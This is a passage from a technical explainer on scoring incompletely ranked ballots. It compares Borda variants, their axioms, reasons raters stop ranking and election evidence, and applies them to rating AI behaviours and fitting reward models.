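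With the premise in place, the averaged totals convert into mean utilities as before (divide by 100 raters, add 1 and divide by 5):

| Option | Mean utility, uniform | Mean score, centroid weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.286 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.293 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.254 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.167 |

The last column repeats the calculation with rank-order centroid weights, which suit a list with a few outstanding options. The method is the same, because averaging over the remaining places requires only that the options be interchangeable in advance. A first place is worth 0.521, and each blank after it is worth the mean of 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063, or 0.160. B still wins, but A is a close second and C falls well behind because its score depends on second places and blanks. The mirror image of these weights, which suits a list with one harmful option, gives a tie between B and C at 0.636 on a scale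 from 0 to 1, with A at 0.573. B therefore comes first or ties for first under all three assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

B's lead is more vulnerable to a failure of the premise about stopping. The thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 points correspond to utilities of 0.3 and 0.5. If the named answers keep their value of 0.8, A wins when the true average utility of the blanks is below 0.3, and C wins when it is above 0.5. The pessimistic rule in effect sets this average at 0.2, and the optimistic rule sets it at 0.6.

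The averaged rule also doesn't use one rater's ballot to infer another's missing rankings. Twenty raters in the example wrote B, C, D, A, and another twenty wrote only B. Every complete ballot with B first has C second and A last, so it is reasonable to guess that many of the raters who stopped at B have the same order in mind. If all twenty did, C would gain 20 points, A would lose 20, and C would beat B by 180 to 170. The equiprobable-utility assumption rules out this inference because it treats raters as independent and all completions as equally likely.

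### Axioms that separate the rules

Social choice theorists often defend a voting rule by a different route, without any assumption about utilities. They list properties, called *axioms*, that a good rule should have, and prove that only one rule has them all. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) credits the best-known result of this kind for the Borda rule to a 1974 paper by H. Peyton Young, which deals with complete rankings. It uses four axioms:

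- *Neutrality*: the names of the options make no difference.
- *Consistency*, also called reinforcement: if two separate groups of voters have winners in common, those are the winners when the groups vote together.
- *Faithfulness*: if there is only one voter, her first choice wins.
- *Cancellation*: if, for every pair of options, as many voters prefer one as prefer the other, then all the options tie.

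Terzopoulou and Endriss extend this approach to truncated ballots. They first identify the *Borda class*, the rules that keep one-point steps between ranked options and give all unranked options the same score, which can be any number below the last ranked option's score. Four fairly uncontroversial axioms narrow the field to rules that add up points by place: neutrality, reinforcement, *anonymity* (the voters' names make no difference) and *continuity* (a large enough group determines the outcome). Two more pick out the Borda class. *Monotonicity* requires that if a winning option swaps places with one ranked above it on some ballot, the option that moved up becomes the only winner. *Top-cancellation* requires that if all voters rank the same set of options above everything else, and their preferences within that set balance out pair by pair, the rule treats every option in the set alike.

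The Borda class excludes "shortsighted Borda", a rule the same researchers proposed in 2019 that gives unranked options as many points as the last ranked one. Under that rule, a ballot that names a single answer has no effect, so the forty complete ballots alone would decide the example, and C would win. Terzopoulou and Endriss consider this rule better suited to voters who haven't compared the unranked options with the ranked ones.

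Within the class, one further axiom is enough to single out each of the three rules. Suppose a rater who wrote only A goes back and adds C in second place. The points on her ballot change as follows:

| Rule | A | C | B and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 3, no change | 0 to 2 | 0, no change |
| Averaged | 3, no change | 1 to 2 | 1 to 0.5 |
| Optimistic | 3, no change | 2, no change | 2 to 1 |

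The axiom for the pessimistic rule is *bot-indifference*, which requires that adding C not affect whether B or D wins, as long as C itself doesn't win. The idea is that whether an option wins shouldn't depend on how many others share the bottom of the ballot with it. Only the pessimistic rule leaves B and D where they were when C is added.

The axiom for the optimistic rule is *dom-power*, which requires that adding C not affect whether A wins. The rater already preferred A to C, so A's support against C is unchanged, and C shouldn't gain on A. The optimistic rule is the only one in the class that prevents this gain.

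However, Terzopoulou and Endriss state dom-power slightly too strongly for the optimistic rule itself to satisfy it. Suppose one voter names only A, a second names only B, and a third ranks B, A, C, D. Under the optimistic rule, B beats A by 8 points to 7. If the first voter now adds C, B drops to 7 and A becomes a joint winner, which the axiom forbids. The problem disappears if the axiom applies only when none of the other unranked options is in contention, and their proof that no other rule qualifies uses only such cases.

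The averaged rule follows from *full-cancellation*, which is Young's cancellation axiom applied to truncated ballots. It requires all options to tie when, for every pair, as many voters prefer one option as prefer the other. Voters who leave both options of a pair unranked count for neither side. Suppose two voters name only A, a third ranks B, C, D, A, and a fourth ranks D, C, B, A. A splits two to two against each other option, and every pair among B, C and D splits one to one, so all four options must tie. A has 6 points, and each of the others has 4 from the complete ballots plus two blanks, so a blank must be worth exactly 1. Under the pessimistic rule A wins by 6 to 4, and under the optimistic rule it loses by 6 to 8. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove the general result by building similarly balanced sets of ballots for every m and k. They can also drop anonymity, continuity and top-cancellation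 from the list of axioms, because these follow from full-cancellation together with neutrality, reinforcement and monotonicity.

The three rules can pick different winners even in very small groups. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example with three voters in the workshop version of *The Borda Class*. One voter ranks A and then B, one ranks only B, and one ranks C, D, A, B in that order. B wins under the pessimistic rule with 5 points, A and B tie under the averaged rule with 5 each, and A and C tie under the optimistic rule with 6 each.

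Whether a developer should give weight to any of these axioms depends on what else the rule does. Bot-indifference sounds fair to B and D, but the pessimistic rule can choose a *Condorcet loser*, an option that loses a head-to-head vote against every other. In an example from Terzopoulou and Endriss, four of nine voters name only option *a*. The other five rank all four options in various orders, but always with *a* last. A majority therefore prefers each of the other options to *a*, yet *a* wins with 12 points while the others have 10 each. A developer who used this rule to choose between AI behaviours could likewise adopt the one that most raters considered the worst.

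The optimistic rule can go wrong in the same way, with the roles of long and short ballots reversed. Suppose there are three options and fourteen voters. Four voters rank *a* first and complete their ballots, two with *b* second and two with *c* second. Five voters name only *b*, and five name only *c*. Head to head, *b* and *c* each beat *a* by 5 votes to 4. But *a* wins with 18 points, 10 of them from ballots that leave it unranked, against 17 for each of the others.

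The averaged rule never elects a Condorcet loser. An option's margin over another is the number of voters who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other. Under the averaged rule, an option's total is half the sum of its margins over all the other options, plus a constant that is the same for every option. A Condorcet loser has only negative margins, so it has a negative sum. The sums for all the options add up to zero, because each margin appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so some other option must have a higher total.

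That is a strong practical argument for the averaged rule, but the axioms prove it correct only under certain assumptions about utility. The cancellation axiom implies that two opposite ballots, A, B, C, D and D, C, B, A, leave all four options tied. Centroid weights instead give A and D 0.583 each from the pair, and B and C 0.417 each. Any reason a developer has to think that first choices are far better than second choices also counts against the cancellation axiom.

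### Ballots with other kinds of gaps

A rater may leave a ballot unfinished by listing only their top choices. Another may know which answer is best and which is dangerous but have no opinion about the ones in between. Baumeister and colleagues call that ballot *doubly truncated*. A third may have compared only some pairs. *A Borda count for partially ordered ballots* (Cullinan, Hsiao and Polett, 2014) defines the *partial Borda count*, a score that covers all these cases.

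It applies to any *partial order*, a set of preferences in which some pairs of options may have no order but the ones that do are consistent with one another. Koffi (2015), in *Exploring a Generalized Partial Borda Count Voting System*, a student thesis at Bard College, sets out how it works. For each option, count the number d of options that the voter places below it and the number i of options that she neither places above it nor below it. The option's score is

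2d + i.

On a complete ballot i is always 0, so the scores are twice the Borda points. On a truncated ballot, an unranked option has nothing below it and m − k − 1 options with no order relative to it, so its score is m − k − 1, twice what it gets under the averaged rule. After halving, an option gets one point for each option below it and half a point for each option with no order relative to it. If a rater says only that B is the best of four answers and A the worst, B gets 3 points, C and D get 1.5 each, and A gets 0.

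Cullinan and colleagues characterised this score mathematically. According to Terzopoulou and Endriss, the characterisation applies Young's four axioms to partial orders. Koffi examined whether other weights, such as 3d + i, keep the same properties. On the four balanced ballots above, 3d + i gives A 18 points and every other option 16, so it violates the cancellation axiom.

*Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory* (2007) reaches the same treatment of blanks through a different argument, based on which point systems an analyst can recover from pairwise comparisons between the options. For complete rankings, the only possible systems are the Borda points and their negatives. For ballots that rank the top k options, the corresponding system keeps the Borda points for the ranked options and gives each unranked option the average of the remaining points.

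The partial Borda count matches expected utilities on truncated and doubly truncated ballots, but not on every partial order. Suppose there are three answers and a rater says only that A is better than B. Three complete rankings fit that statement: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. If they are equally likely, A averages 1.67 Borda points, C averages 1 and B averages 0.33. The partial Borda count, once halved, gives A 1.5, C 1 and B 0.5. It understates the gap because it treats A as equally likely to be above or below C. A is above C in two of the three rankings, since an answer ranked above another is more likely to be good. A developer who collects scattered pairwise judgements must therefore choose between satisfying the cancellation axiom and matching the expected utilities, whereas lists of top choices allow both.

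### How often short ballots find the same winner

A developer planning a survey could ask everyone to rank only their top k options. Two studies, neither of which used AI behaviours, have measured how often such ballots give the same winner as complete ones. In both, the researchers started with complete rankings and cut every ballot off at the same k, so the premise about stopping is true by design.

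Ayadi and colleagues generated rankings from the *Mallows model*. This model starts with one reference ranking, and each ranking becomes less likely the more it departs from the reference. For every pair of options in the opposite order, its probability is multiplied by a number φ between 0 and 1. If φ is small, nearly everyone agrees. If φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely. With seven options, they drew 1,000 sets of ballots for each setting and compared the winner under the averaged rule with the full Borda winner:

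| φ | Top 1, 100 voters | Top 1, 500 voters | Top 2, 100 voters | Top 2, 500 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90.2% | 100% | 95.1% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 77.0% | 96.3% | 85.3% | 98.6% |
| 0.9 | 58.8% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 87.3% |
| 1.0 | 43.4% | 39.7% | 57.6% | 58.4% |

A random guess among seven options would be right 14% of the time. When voters tend to have similar preferences, more voters make up for shorter ballots, because the favourite's lead grows faster than the noise. Extra voters don't help if all rankings are equally likely, because there is no favourite.

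Voters need to rank more options when the list is longer, unless agreement is strong. With 20 options, 2,000 voters and φ = 0.9, the top eight places were enough to identify the Borda winner. Ayadi and colleagues also looked for the shortest ballot that gave the right winner in all 1,000 simulated elections. At φ = 0.7, one name was always enough. At φ = 0.9, voters had to rank about 70% of the list in elections with 1,000 voters and about 40% in elections with 2,000. At φ = 1, only complete ballots were enough.

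The researchers also used real ballots from the 2002 Irish election in Dublin North, which had 12 candidates. With random samples of 50 voters and three places per ballot, the averaged rule picked the Borda winner about 75% of the time. A top-heavy method that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on picked its own full-ballot winner 92% of the time. Short ballots change the result less often under such a method because most of the points go to the top places. The same should be true of centroid weights, so a developer who believes her list contains a few outstanding behaviours can probably ask raters to fill fewer places.

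Ayadi and colleagues report that giving unranked options 0 points led to very similar success rates. This must be true for top-1 ballots, because all three rules then pick the option with the most first places. The pessimistic and averaged rules also treat top-2 ballots among seven options similarly. The second choice's lead over an unranked option is 83% of the first choice's lead under the pessimistic rule and 75% under the averaged rule, but 50% under the optimistic rule. Similar success rates can't be assumed from these results when raters decide how many options to rank, as the hundred ballots show.

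Filmus and Oren, in *Efficient Voting via The Top-k Elicitation Scheme*, concentrate on the hardest case, in which all rankings are equally likely. Their algorithm, FairCutoff, gives each unranked option the average of the remaining points, so under Borda scoring it is the same as the averaged rule. In simulations with 20 candidates and 2,000 voters, they compared it with a rule that gives unranked options 0 points and with an optimal method. The optimal method samples many completions of the ballots to estimate each option's chance of winning, then picks the most likely winner. FairCutoff did better than the 0-point rule and in most cases matched the optimal method, which is good evidence for the averaged rule when its assumptions hold.

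Filmus and Oren also explain why Borda needs long ballots here. They split the variance of an option's points into a part that the top k places reveal and a part that stays hidden. For 20 options, their formulas imply that the top five places reveal 58% of the variance and the top ten reveal 88%. If all the options are nearly level, even a small hidden part can reverse the order of the leaders. They prove that the winner on long lists is predictable with near certainty only if the number of places voters fill in grows in proportion to the length of the list. For the top-heavy method, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, that number need only grow a little faster than the logarithm of the length.

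Selecting the wrong winner matters little if its total is close to the best one, as it usually is when all rankings are equally likely. Ayadi and colleagues therefore also measured the ratio of the true winner's full-ballot Borda score to that of the selected option. In the worst case with seven options and top-2 ballots, the true winner has 2.9 times the score of the option selected by the pessimistic rule. For the averaged rule, the worst ratio is at least 3. The pessimistic rule is the best possible method by this measure because it guards against the worst completion of the blanks, while the averaged rule gives all completions equal weight. But the ratios in the simulations and the Dublin data were far lower than these worst-case values. The ratios also depend on counting a last place as exactly 0, and would be smaller in expected utilities, where a last place is worth more than 0.

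A developer with a divisive question has less reason to trust short ballots than both studies suggest. In the Mallows model, every voter's ranking is a noisy copy of the same reference ranking, so the best option tends to be near the top of everyone's ballot. Raters of AI behaviour may instead split into opposing camps. In the earlier example, half the raters put A first and half put it last, and C won because everyone ranked it second. If the developer asks only for first choices, C gets no votes and A wins, however many raters take part. If the developer asks for the top two, C leads again under the averaged rule, with an average of 2 points to A's 1.75, but the two tie at 2 under the optimistic rule.

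## Why raters leave options unranked

The averaged rule assumes that where a rater stops ranking is unrelated to her utilities. But raters who choose where to stop may do so for several reasons, and an unranked option can have very different utilities depending on the reason.

### What a blank can mean

Take a ballot that names one answer out of four. In units of utility, the named answer's lead over each blank is 0.6 under the pessimistic rule, 0.4 under the averaged rule and 0.2 under the optimistic rule. If utilities are independent and uniform, the true expected lead depends on why the rater stopped:

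| Why the rater stopped | Expected lead over each blank | Closest rule | How the other rules err |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form had only one place | 0.40 | Averaged | Pessimistic overstates the lead, optimistic understates it |
| She tired after choosing a favourite | 0.40 | Averaged | Pessimistic overstates the lead, optimistic understates it |
| She read or understood only the answer she named | 0 | Optimistic | All three overstate the lead |
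| The other answers seemed equally good | 0.33 | Averaged | Pessimistic overstates the lead, optimistic understates it |
| The other answers seemed unacceptable | 0.50 | Pessimistic | Averaged and optimistic give the ballot too little weight |
| She wanted to help her favourite win | 0.40 on average, but 0.20 over her real second choice | Averaged | Pessimistic rewards the tactic, optimistic removes the incentive |

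An answer that a rater never read has an expected utility of 0.5 for her, however she ranked the others. If she read only A and B and ranked A first, their expected utilities are 0.67 and 0.33, so each unread answer should score higher than B, but all three rules score it lower. If she read only A, her ballot contains no comparison.

A rater who finds the remaining answers equally good has in effect two levels of utility, one for her favourite and one for everything else. If these are two random draws between 0 and 1, the higher averages 0.67 and the lower 0.33, so her favourite leads by 0.33 on average. If she also thinks the rest are nearly as good as her favourite, the lead is close to zero and the optimistic rule fits best.

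Papers on truncated ballots explain unranked candidates in different ways. *Preferences on Ranked-Choice Ballots* (Duricy, 2022) assumes that all unranked candidates have the same utility for the voter. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) treats an unlisted candidate as unacceptable. Both are assumptions rather than findings about voters, and they can lead to different winners.

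### Ranking only what one likes

Suppose utilities are still independent and uniform, but raters rank exactly the answers they value above 0.5. A ranked answer's utility lies between 0.5 and 1, and an unranked answer's lies between 0 and 0.5. A ballot that names only A implies an expected utility of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for each other answer. A complete ballot implies expected utilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, from first place to last, because a rater who ranks all four answers must value all four above 0.5.

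Here are the average utilities for the hundred ballots in the earlier example under three explanations of the sixty short ones:

| Why sixty raters named one answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping was unrelated to utility | 0.52 | **0.54** | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| They ranked only answers worth more than 0.5 | **0.61** | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| They had read only the answer they named | 0.42 | 0.52 | **0.58** | 0.48 |

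A replaces B as the winner in the second row because the stopping rule has changed; the ballots and the distribution of utilities are the same. The named answer's lead on a short ballot rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while the gap between first and last place on a complete ballot falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Both changes help A, because most of its support comes from short ballots and most of B's and C's comes from complete ones.

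The pessimistic rule also picks A, but it doesn't reproduce these utilities. It makes the lead on a short ballot equal to the gap between first and last place on a complete ballot, whereas with a threshold of 0.5 the lead should be two-thirds larger.

A wins at any threshold t above 0, not just at 0.5. When a ballot names a single answer, that answer has an expected utility of (1 + t)/2 and each blank has t/2, so the lead is always 0.5. The gaps on complete ballots are proportional to 1 − t, so they shrink as t rises. Across all ballots, A leads B by an average of 0.1t.

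A developer can test the threshold explanation by checking how many answers each rater ranked. If utilities are independent and uniform and everyone's threshold is 0.5, then out of a hundred raters, about 6 should rank no answers, 25 should rank one, 38 should rank two, 25 should rank three, and 6 should rank all four. The invented ballots, with sixty short and forty complete, don't fit this pattern, but they could come from raters with different thresholds. The lead on a short ballot is 0.5 at any threshold, so A still wins as long as the raters who completed their ballots had thresholds above 0.

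### Evidence from elections

The news site IVN reported an exit poll of 635 voters in two special elections for the New York City Council in February 2021. Thirty-nine percent had ranked only one candidate, most commonly because it was the only one they liked, which suggests that they left out candidates who fell below some threshold of liking. Another exit poll covered 1,662 Democratic voters in that year's mayoral primary. According to IVN's *Ranked Choice Voting Gets Positive Review in NYC, Despite Tally Blunder*, 83% ranked at least two candidates and 42% used all five places. Those who ranked only one said they had only one preference, which could mean that they disliked the other candidates, knew nothing about them or didn't care which of them won.

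Limits on how many candidates voters may rank can't explain most short ballots. Minneapolis lets voters rank three candidates and New York five, but Alaska's final ballot has at most four candidates and voters can rank them all. Yet *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) reports that in six of Alaska's thirteen ranked-choice elections in 2022, the winner finished without a majority of all votes cast, because many voters had ranked only some of the candidates. Duricy cites a collection of 17 elections in which voters never ranked much more than 80% of the candidates on average, and an experiment by Nielson (2017) in which most respondents ranked far fewer than all the candidates. These figures don't show why people stop ranking, and none of the studies discussed here tests the reasons experimentally.

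New York's 2021 mayoral primary provides some evidence that when voters stop ranking can be related to whom they prefer. Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes in the final round of an instant runoff. Many ballots were *exhausted* by then, meaning they ranked neither finalist. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) completes each exhausted ballot by copying the pattern of full ballots with the same first choice. Garcia then wins with high probability, which suggests that people who preferred her to Adams were more likely to stop early. The limit of five places wasn't the cause, since enough voters had left places empty. Only four of 52 New York elections had outcomes that could change in this way.

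The method assumes that voters who stopped resemble those who continued. The ballots from Alaska's special election for the US House in 2022, which McCune and Naber (2026) reproduce in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, show how much can depend on that:

| First choice | Ranked only this candidate | More common second choice | Other second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
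| Begich | 11,262 | Palin, 27,070 | Peltola, 15,478 |
| Palin | 21,237 | Begich, 34,078 | Peltola, 3,659 |
| Peltola | 23,733 | Begich, 47,407 | Palin, 4,647 |

Instant runoff eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,265 to 86,044. Of Begich's voters who named a second choice, 64% chose Palin. If the 11,262 who named only Begich had split the same way, Peltola would still have won by about 2,150 votes, but Palin would have won if more than 73% of them had preferred her. Voters who ranked only Begich may well be less attached to his party than those who also ranked Palin, or they may dislike both other candidates. We can't tell which from the ballots.

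The Borda result is much less sensitive to how blanks are scored. Begich wins whether a blank earns 0 points, half a point or 1 point, because so many supporters of the other two candidates put him second. Since 30% of voters in this election named only one candidate, a developer shouldn't assume that many short ballots make a result fragile.

McCune and Naber studied 1,070 Scottish local elections with more than 5.4 million ballots. These elections use the *single transferable vote*, a version of instant runoff that fills several seats. By the final round, 27.9% of ballots were exhausted. Completing these ballots under extreme assumptions could change a substantial number of outcomes, but doing so proportionally changed only 3.5% of seats.

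Forcing voters to stop has a similarly small effect if they may rank at least three candidates. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, took 1,171 elections in which voters could rank everyone and recalculated the instant-runoff winner from only the top places:

| Places counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner as with the full ballots | 76.1% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 99.7% |

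These percentages don't carry over directly to Borda scores. Instant runoff uses a voter's third choice only after eliminating the first two, while Borda counts every place from the start. Dickerson and colleagues also point out that a real limit on the number of places may change how people fill them. A voter with only three places may leave out a favourite who has no chance and use the place for a stronger candidate.

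Assumptions about short ballots can also change how voting methods compare. In earlier simulations with complete ballots, *Condorcet methods*, which elect any candidate who beats every other one head to head, chose much more moderate winners than instant runoff did. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more realistic voters, many of whom left some candidates unranked, and most of the difference disappeared.

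### The order in which raters see the options

Where a rater stops ranking may depend on more than her preferences. *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) models a voter who sees the options one at a time. She adds an option to her ballot only if it is acceptable and better than everything she has seen so far, and she never removes one. The best option so far is the *anchor* against which she judges the next.

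Suppose a rater prefers the four answers in the order B, C, D, A and finds them all acceptable. If she sees B first, she names only B because no later answer beats it. If she sees the answers from worst to best, she lists all four. The twenty ballots in the example with only B and the twenty with B, C, D, A could therefore come from forty raters with identical preferences.

The model also conflicts with the assumption that raters prefer every ranked option to every unranked one. If the same rater sees A, C, D and B in that order, she keeps A and C, passes over D because she likes it less than C, and then adds B. Her ballot ranks B first, C second and A third. All three scoring rules give A one point and D none, although she prefers D to A.

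Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that a rule based on such ballots is immune to the order of presentation if and only if it uses nothing but each voter's first choice. The favourite always ends up at the top, while the order of presentation can change everything below it. Plurality is therefore immune, but it ignores the rest of the ranking. On the hundred ballots, it ties A and B at 40 first places each.

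The paper's result follows from an assumption about how raters choose, not from an experiment. The paper cites evidence that evaluators judge a candidate more harshly after seeing better ones, but a rater who can see all four answers on one screen and revise her ranking should be less affected. Showing each rater the options in a separate random order also helps. In the model, if all the options are acceptable, a rater then always lists her favourite, and lists her second choice half the time, her third a third of the time and her fourth a quarter of the time. The ballots are still too short, but no option is consistently disadvantaged by its position. OpenAI randomly assigned letters to the responses for each prompt. This evens out position effects over many prompts, but not within one prompt if all its raters saw the same order.

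### "Unacceptable" marks in OpenAI's rankings

OpenAI's released rankings contain some direct evidence about thresholds. Before ranking the four responses to a prompt, raters could mark any number of them as unacceptable. According to the data description, the mark was for disqualifying problems (safety violations or extremely poor quality), and raters had to explain each use. They then ranked all four responses, including any they had marked, so the marks add information to complete rankings. About 27% of the 18,384 assessments include at least one mark.

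On the prompt about giving up beef, twelve raters put response D last or tied for last, and eight of them also marked it unacceptable. Ranking a response last therefore didn't always mean rejecting it, and Borda scores can't show which raters did.

The marks can be turned into utilities with the threshold calculation. On this prompt, raters marked 15 of the 56 responses they judged, or 27%. If utilities are uniform and everyone has the same threshold, that threshold is about 0.27. Two raters who both rank the responses A, B, C, D then have these expected utilities:

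| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing unacceptable | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Marks only D unacceptable | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Marks ignored | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

For the rater who marked D, the gap between C and D is more than twice as large as for the one who didn't.

Raters may not have all used the mark in the same way. Many objected to D because it told people what to do, which is neither a safety violation nor obviously poor quality. One rater marked all four responses for a reason that wasn't specific to any of them, and still ranked them. A developer should treat a mark as evidence of low utility, not as proof that the rater has a fixed threshold.

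Marks like these would be more useful on truncated ballots, where the ranking alone doesn't show why the rater stopped. A form could let a rater who stops early mark the remaining behaviours as unacceptable, about equally good, or not considered. This takes much less time than ranking them, and the developer can then use a different score for each answer.

### Stopping early to help a favourite

Raters may also leave options unranked because a shorter ballot gets them a better result. Steven Brams described this *truncation paradox* in 1982, and Peter Fishburn and Brams developed it in later papers. It occurs when voters get an outcome they prefer by ranking only some of the options, in their true order, instead of all of them.

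Suppose nine raters rank three answers. Five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. On complete ballots B wins by 14 points to 13. If C's supporters now name only C, the result depends on the rule:

- Under the pessimistic rule, each short ballot takes one point from B, so two such ballots are enough for C to win by 13 to 12.
- Under the averaged rule, each takes half a point from B, and C needs three.
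- Under the optimistic rule, B keeps its points and still wins, however many of C's supporters stop early.

B's supporters can do the same. If all nine raters name only their favourite, B wins again by five first places to four, and the developer learns nothing about how they would rank the other answers.

Kamwa (2020), in *Scoring Rules and Scoring Runoff Systems*, calculated how often the paradox can occur with three candidates and a very large electorate. He assumed that every possible division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. He also considered a two-stage method that eliminates the candidate with the lowest score and then holds a majority vote between the other two:

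| Method | Pessimistic | Averaged | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 37.1% | 17.8% | 0% |
| Borda scores followed by a runoff | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

These figures are the shares of cases in which some group could succeed if enough of its members stopped early, not predictions of how often groups would try. A person paid to rank a few responses usually doesn't know the scoring rule or what others will write, so she has little chance to exploit the rule, but an advocacy group that takes part in a public consultation may know both.

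The optimistic rule's immunity holds for any number of options. When a rater shortens her ballot, every option she drops gets the score of the next free place. The ones she likes least rise the most, and the ones she still ranks keep their scores. No option can therefore gain on another that she likes less, so stopping early can't replace the winner with something she prefers.

Kamwa advises against the pessimistic rule and recommends that organisers announce in advance how they will score incomplete ballots. But if raters leave out options they find unacceptable, the pessimistic rule comes closest to their utilities, even though it also gives them the strongest incentive to leave out good options. The optimistic rule removes that incentive but understates their objections. Letting raters mark unacceptable options separately would avoid some of this conflict, although they could also use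 the marks to exaggerate their objections if the marks affected the scores.

### Methods that assume less

Some elections avoid incomplete rankings by rejecting ballots that don't rank every candidate. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) gives Australia as an example. If raters had to rank every item on a long list of AI behaviours, they would make up many of the rankings to finish the form. Other methods accept the blanks and make fewer assumptions about them.

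A developer can treat options that a rater hasn't read as missing data. The interface records which options she opened, and the developer scores her ranking among those alone and gives each of the others the average utility of 0.5. This is correct only if her choice of what to read is unrelated to how much she would like it. A rater may skip a policy because its first line puts her off, and then 0.5 is too high. The developer can prevent this by asking each rater to rank every option in a small random set. Each option then gets fewer judgements. If 1,000 raters each rank four of 64 policies, only about 62 people judge each policy.

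Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang proposed a way to draw conclusions from incomplete ballots without assuming how the raters would have ranked the remaining options. A *possible winner* wins under at least one way of completing the ballots, and a *necessary winner* wins under all of them.

For the Alaskan ballots under Borda scoring, Begich has at least 189,105 points however the short ballots are completed. Palin has at most 184,660, so she is not a possible winner. Peltola could reach 203,210, so she is a possible winner and Begich is not a necessary winner. But that total requires every voter who named only Palin to prefer Peltola to Begich, whereas 90% of the Palin voters who named a second choice picked Begich. The method treats implausible completions like this one the same as likely ones.

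All four answers are possible winners on the hundred ballots, even D, which loses whenever all blanks on a ballot receive the same score. Suppose all sixty raters who named one answer would have put D second. D then has 170 points. If A's supporters split evenly between B and C for third place, and B's supporters put C third, B has 150 points and A and C have 140 each, so D wins. A developer who insisted on a necessary winner would have to ask the raters for more rankings.

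*Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts options into tiers instead of looking for a single winner, and compares only options in different tiers. The developer sets a limit on dissent below 50%. One option can go in a higher tier than another only if the share of raters who disagree is within that limit. If neither option can go above the other, they share a tier.

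A fixed limit on dissent sometimes hides even a unanimous preference. With a limit between 25% and 50%, applying the method to the forty complete ballots puts B, C and D in one tier above A, even though all forty raters prefer C to D. B ties 20 to 20 with both C and D, so it has to share a tier with each of them, and that puts C and D in the same tier.

A developer who wants comparisons that will hold whatever the missing preferences turn out to be has to count every blank comparison as possible disagreement. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that any comparison the method still makes will then hold. On the hundred ballots, however, no more than fifty raters are known to prefer any one answer to another, so the method puts all four answers in a single tier. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not order anything when each person gives only a few preferences about a long list.

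Selective ranking does better on fuller data. In a set of 100 basketball award ballots covering seven players, with 28.6% of the preferences missing, it identified a single top player and left 28.6% of the pairs uncompared. When the researchers dropped another 10% of preferences, Borda reversed 4.8% of its comparisons on average and selective ranking reversed none. In a set of 5,000 complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the raters did not all agree on any pair. Selective ranking produced a full order only when the share of raters it could overrule on any pair rose to about 48%.

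Kadekodi and colleagues also tried the method on AI data, though not on rankings of behaviours. In their data, 123 people had labelled 350 chatbot conversations as toxic, benign or unsure. They used five people's labels to train small models to detect toxicity, then compared the models' predictions with the other 118 people's labels. The error rate, averaged over toxic and benign conversations, was 39.9% with selective aggregation and 44.5% with a version of Borda. Tiers can thus be useful training data, but they don't show how far apart two behaviours are.

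## Fitting scores from pairwise comparisons

Engineers who train language models estimate the distances between behaviours by breaking each ranking into pairs and fitting one score per option. They choose the scores that make the raters' answers most probable. The ballot B, C, D, A becomes six comparisons: B over C, B over D, B over A, C over D, C over A, and D over A. A ballot that names only A becomes three comparisons, with A over each of the other options. It doesn't compare B, C and D with one another, and the fitted scores depend heavily on how the engineers handle such missing pairs.

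### Two models of a ranking

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each option i a score s_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

1/(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the differences between scores affect these chances, so the developer has to fix one point on the scale, for instance by setting the average score to 0.

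Each comparison adds a loss of

log(1 + e^−(s_winner − s_loser)),

which is close to 0 if the winner's score is far above the loser's and grows steadily as the loser's score moves above the winner's. The developer looks for the scores with the smallest total loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents this as the standard way to build a reward model. There, a neural network computes the score from the text of the prompt and the response, so it can also score responses that nobody has ranked. On a fixed list of behaviours, each one can simply have its own score.

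The loss treats all comparisons as independent, although the six from one ballot are not, because a rater who puts B above C and C above D can't put D above B. The loss makes no assumptions about pairs that the developer leaves out.

The *Plackett–Luce model* deals with whole ballots. A rater picks a favourite from the full list, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each time, an option's chance of being the pick is proportional to its strength v = e^s. If a rater ranks options 1 to k in that order and stops, the probability of the ballot is

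v₁/(v₁ + … + v_m) × v₂/(v₂ + … + v_m) × … × v_k/(v_k + … + v_m).

The product ends where the rater stopped ranking, so a ballot that names only A has probability v_A/(v_A + v_B + v_C + v_D). With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) gives an equivalent description, in which each option has a score that is the same for all raters, and each rater adds random noise to every score and ranks the options by the results. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided.

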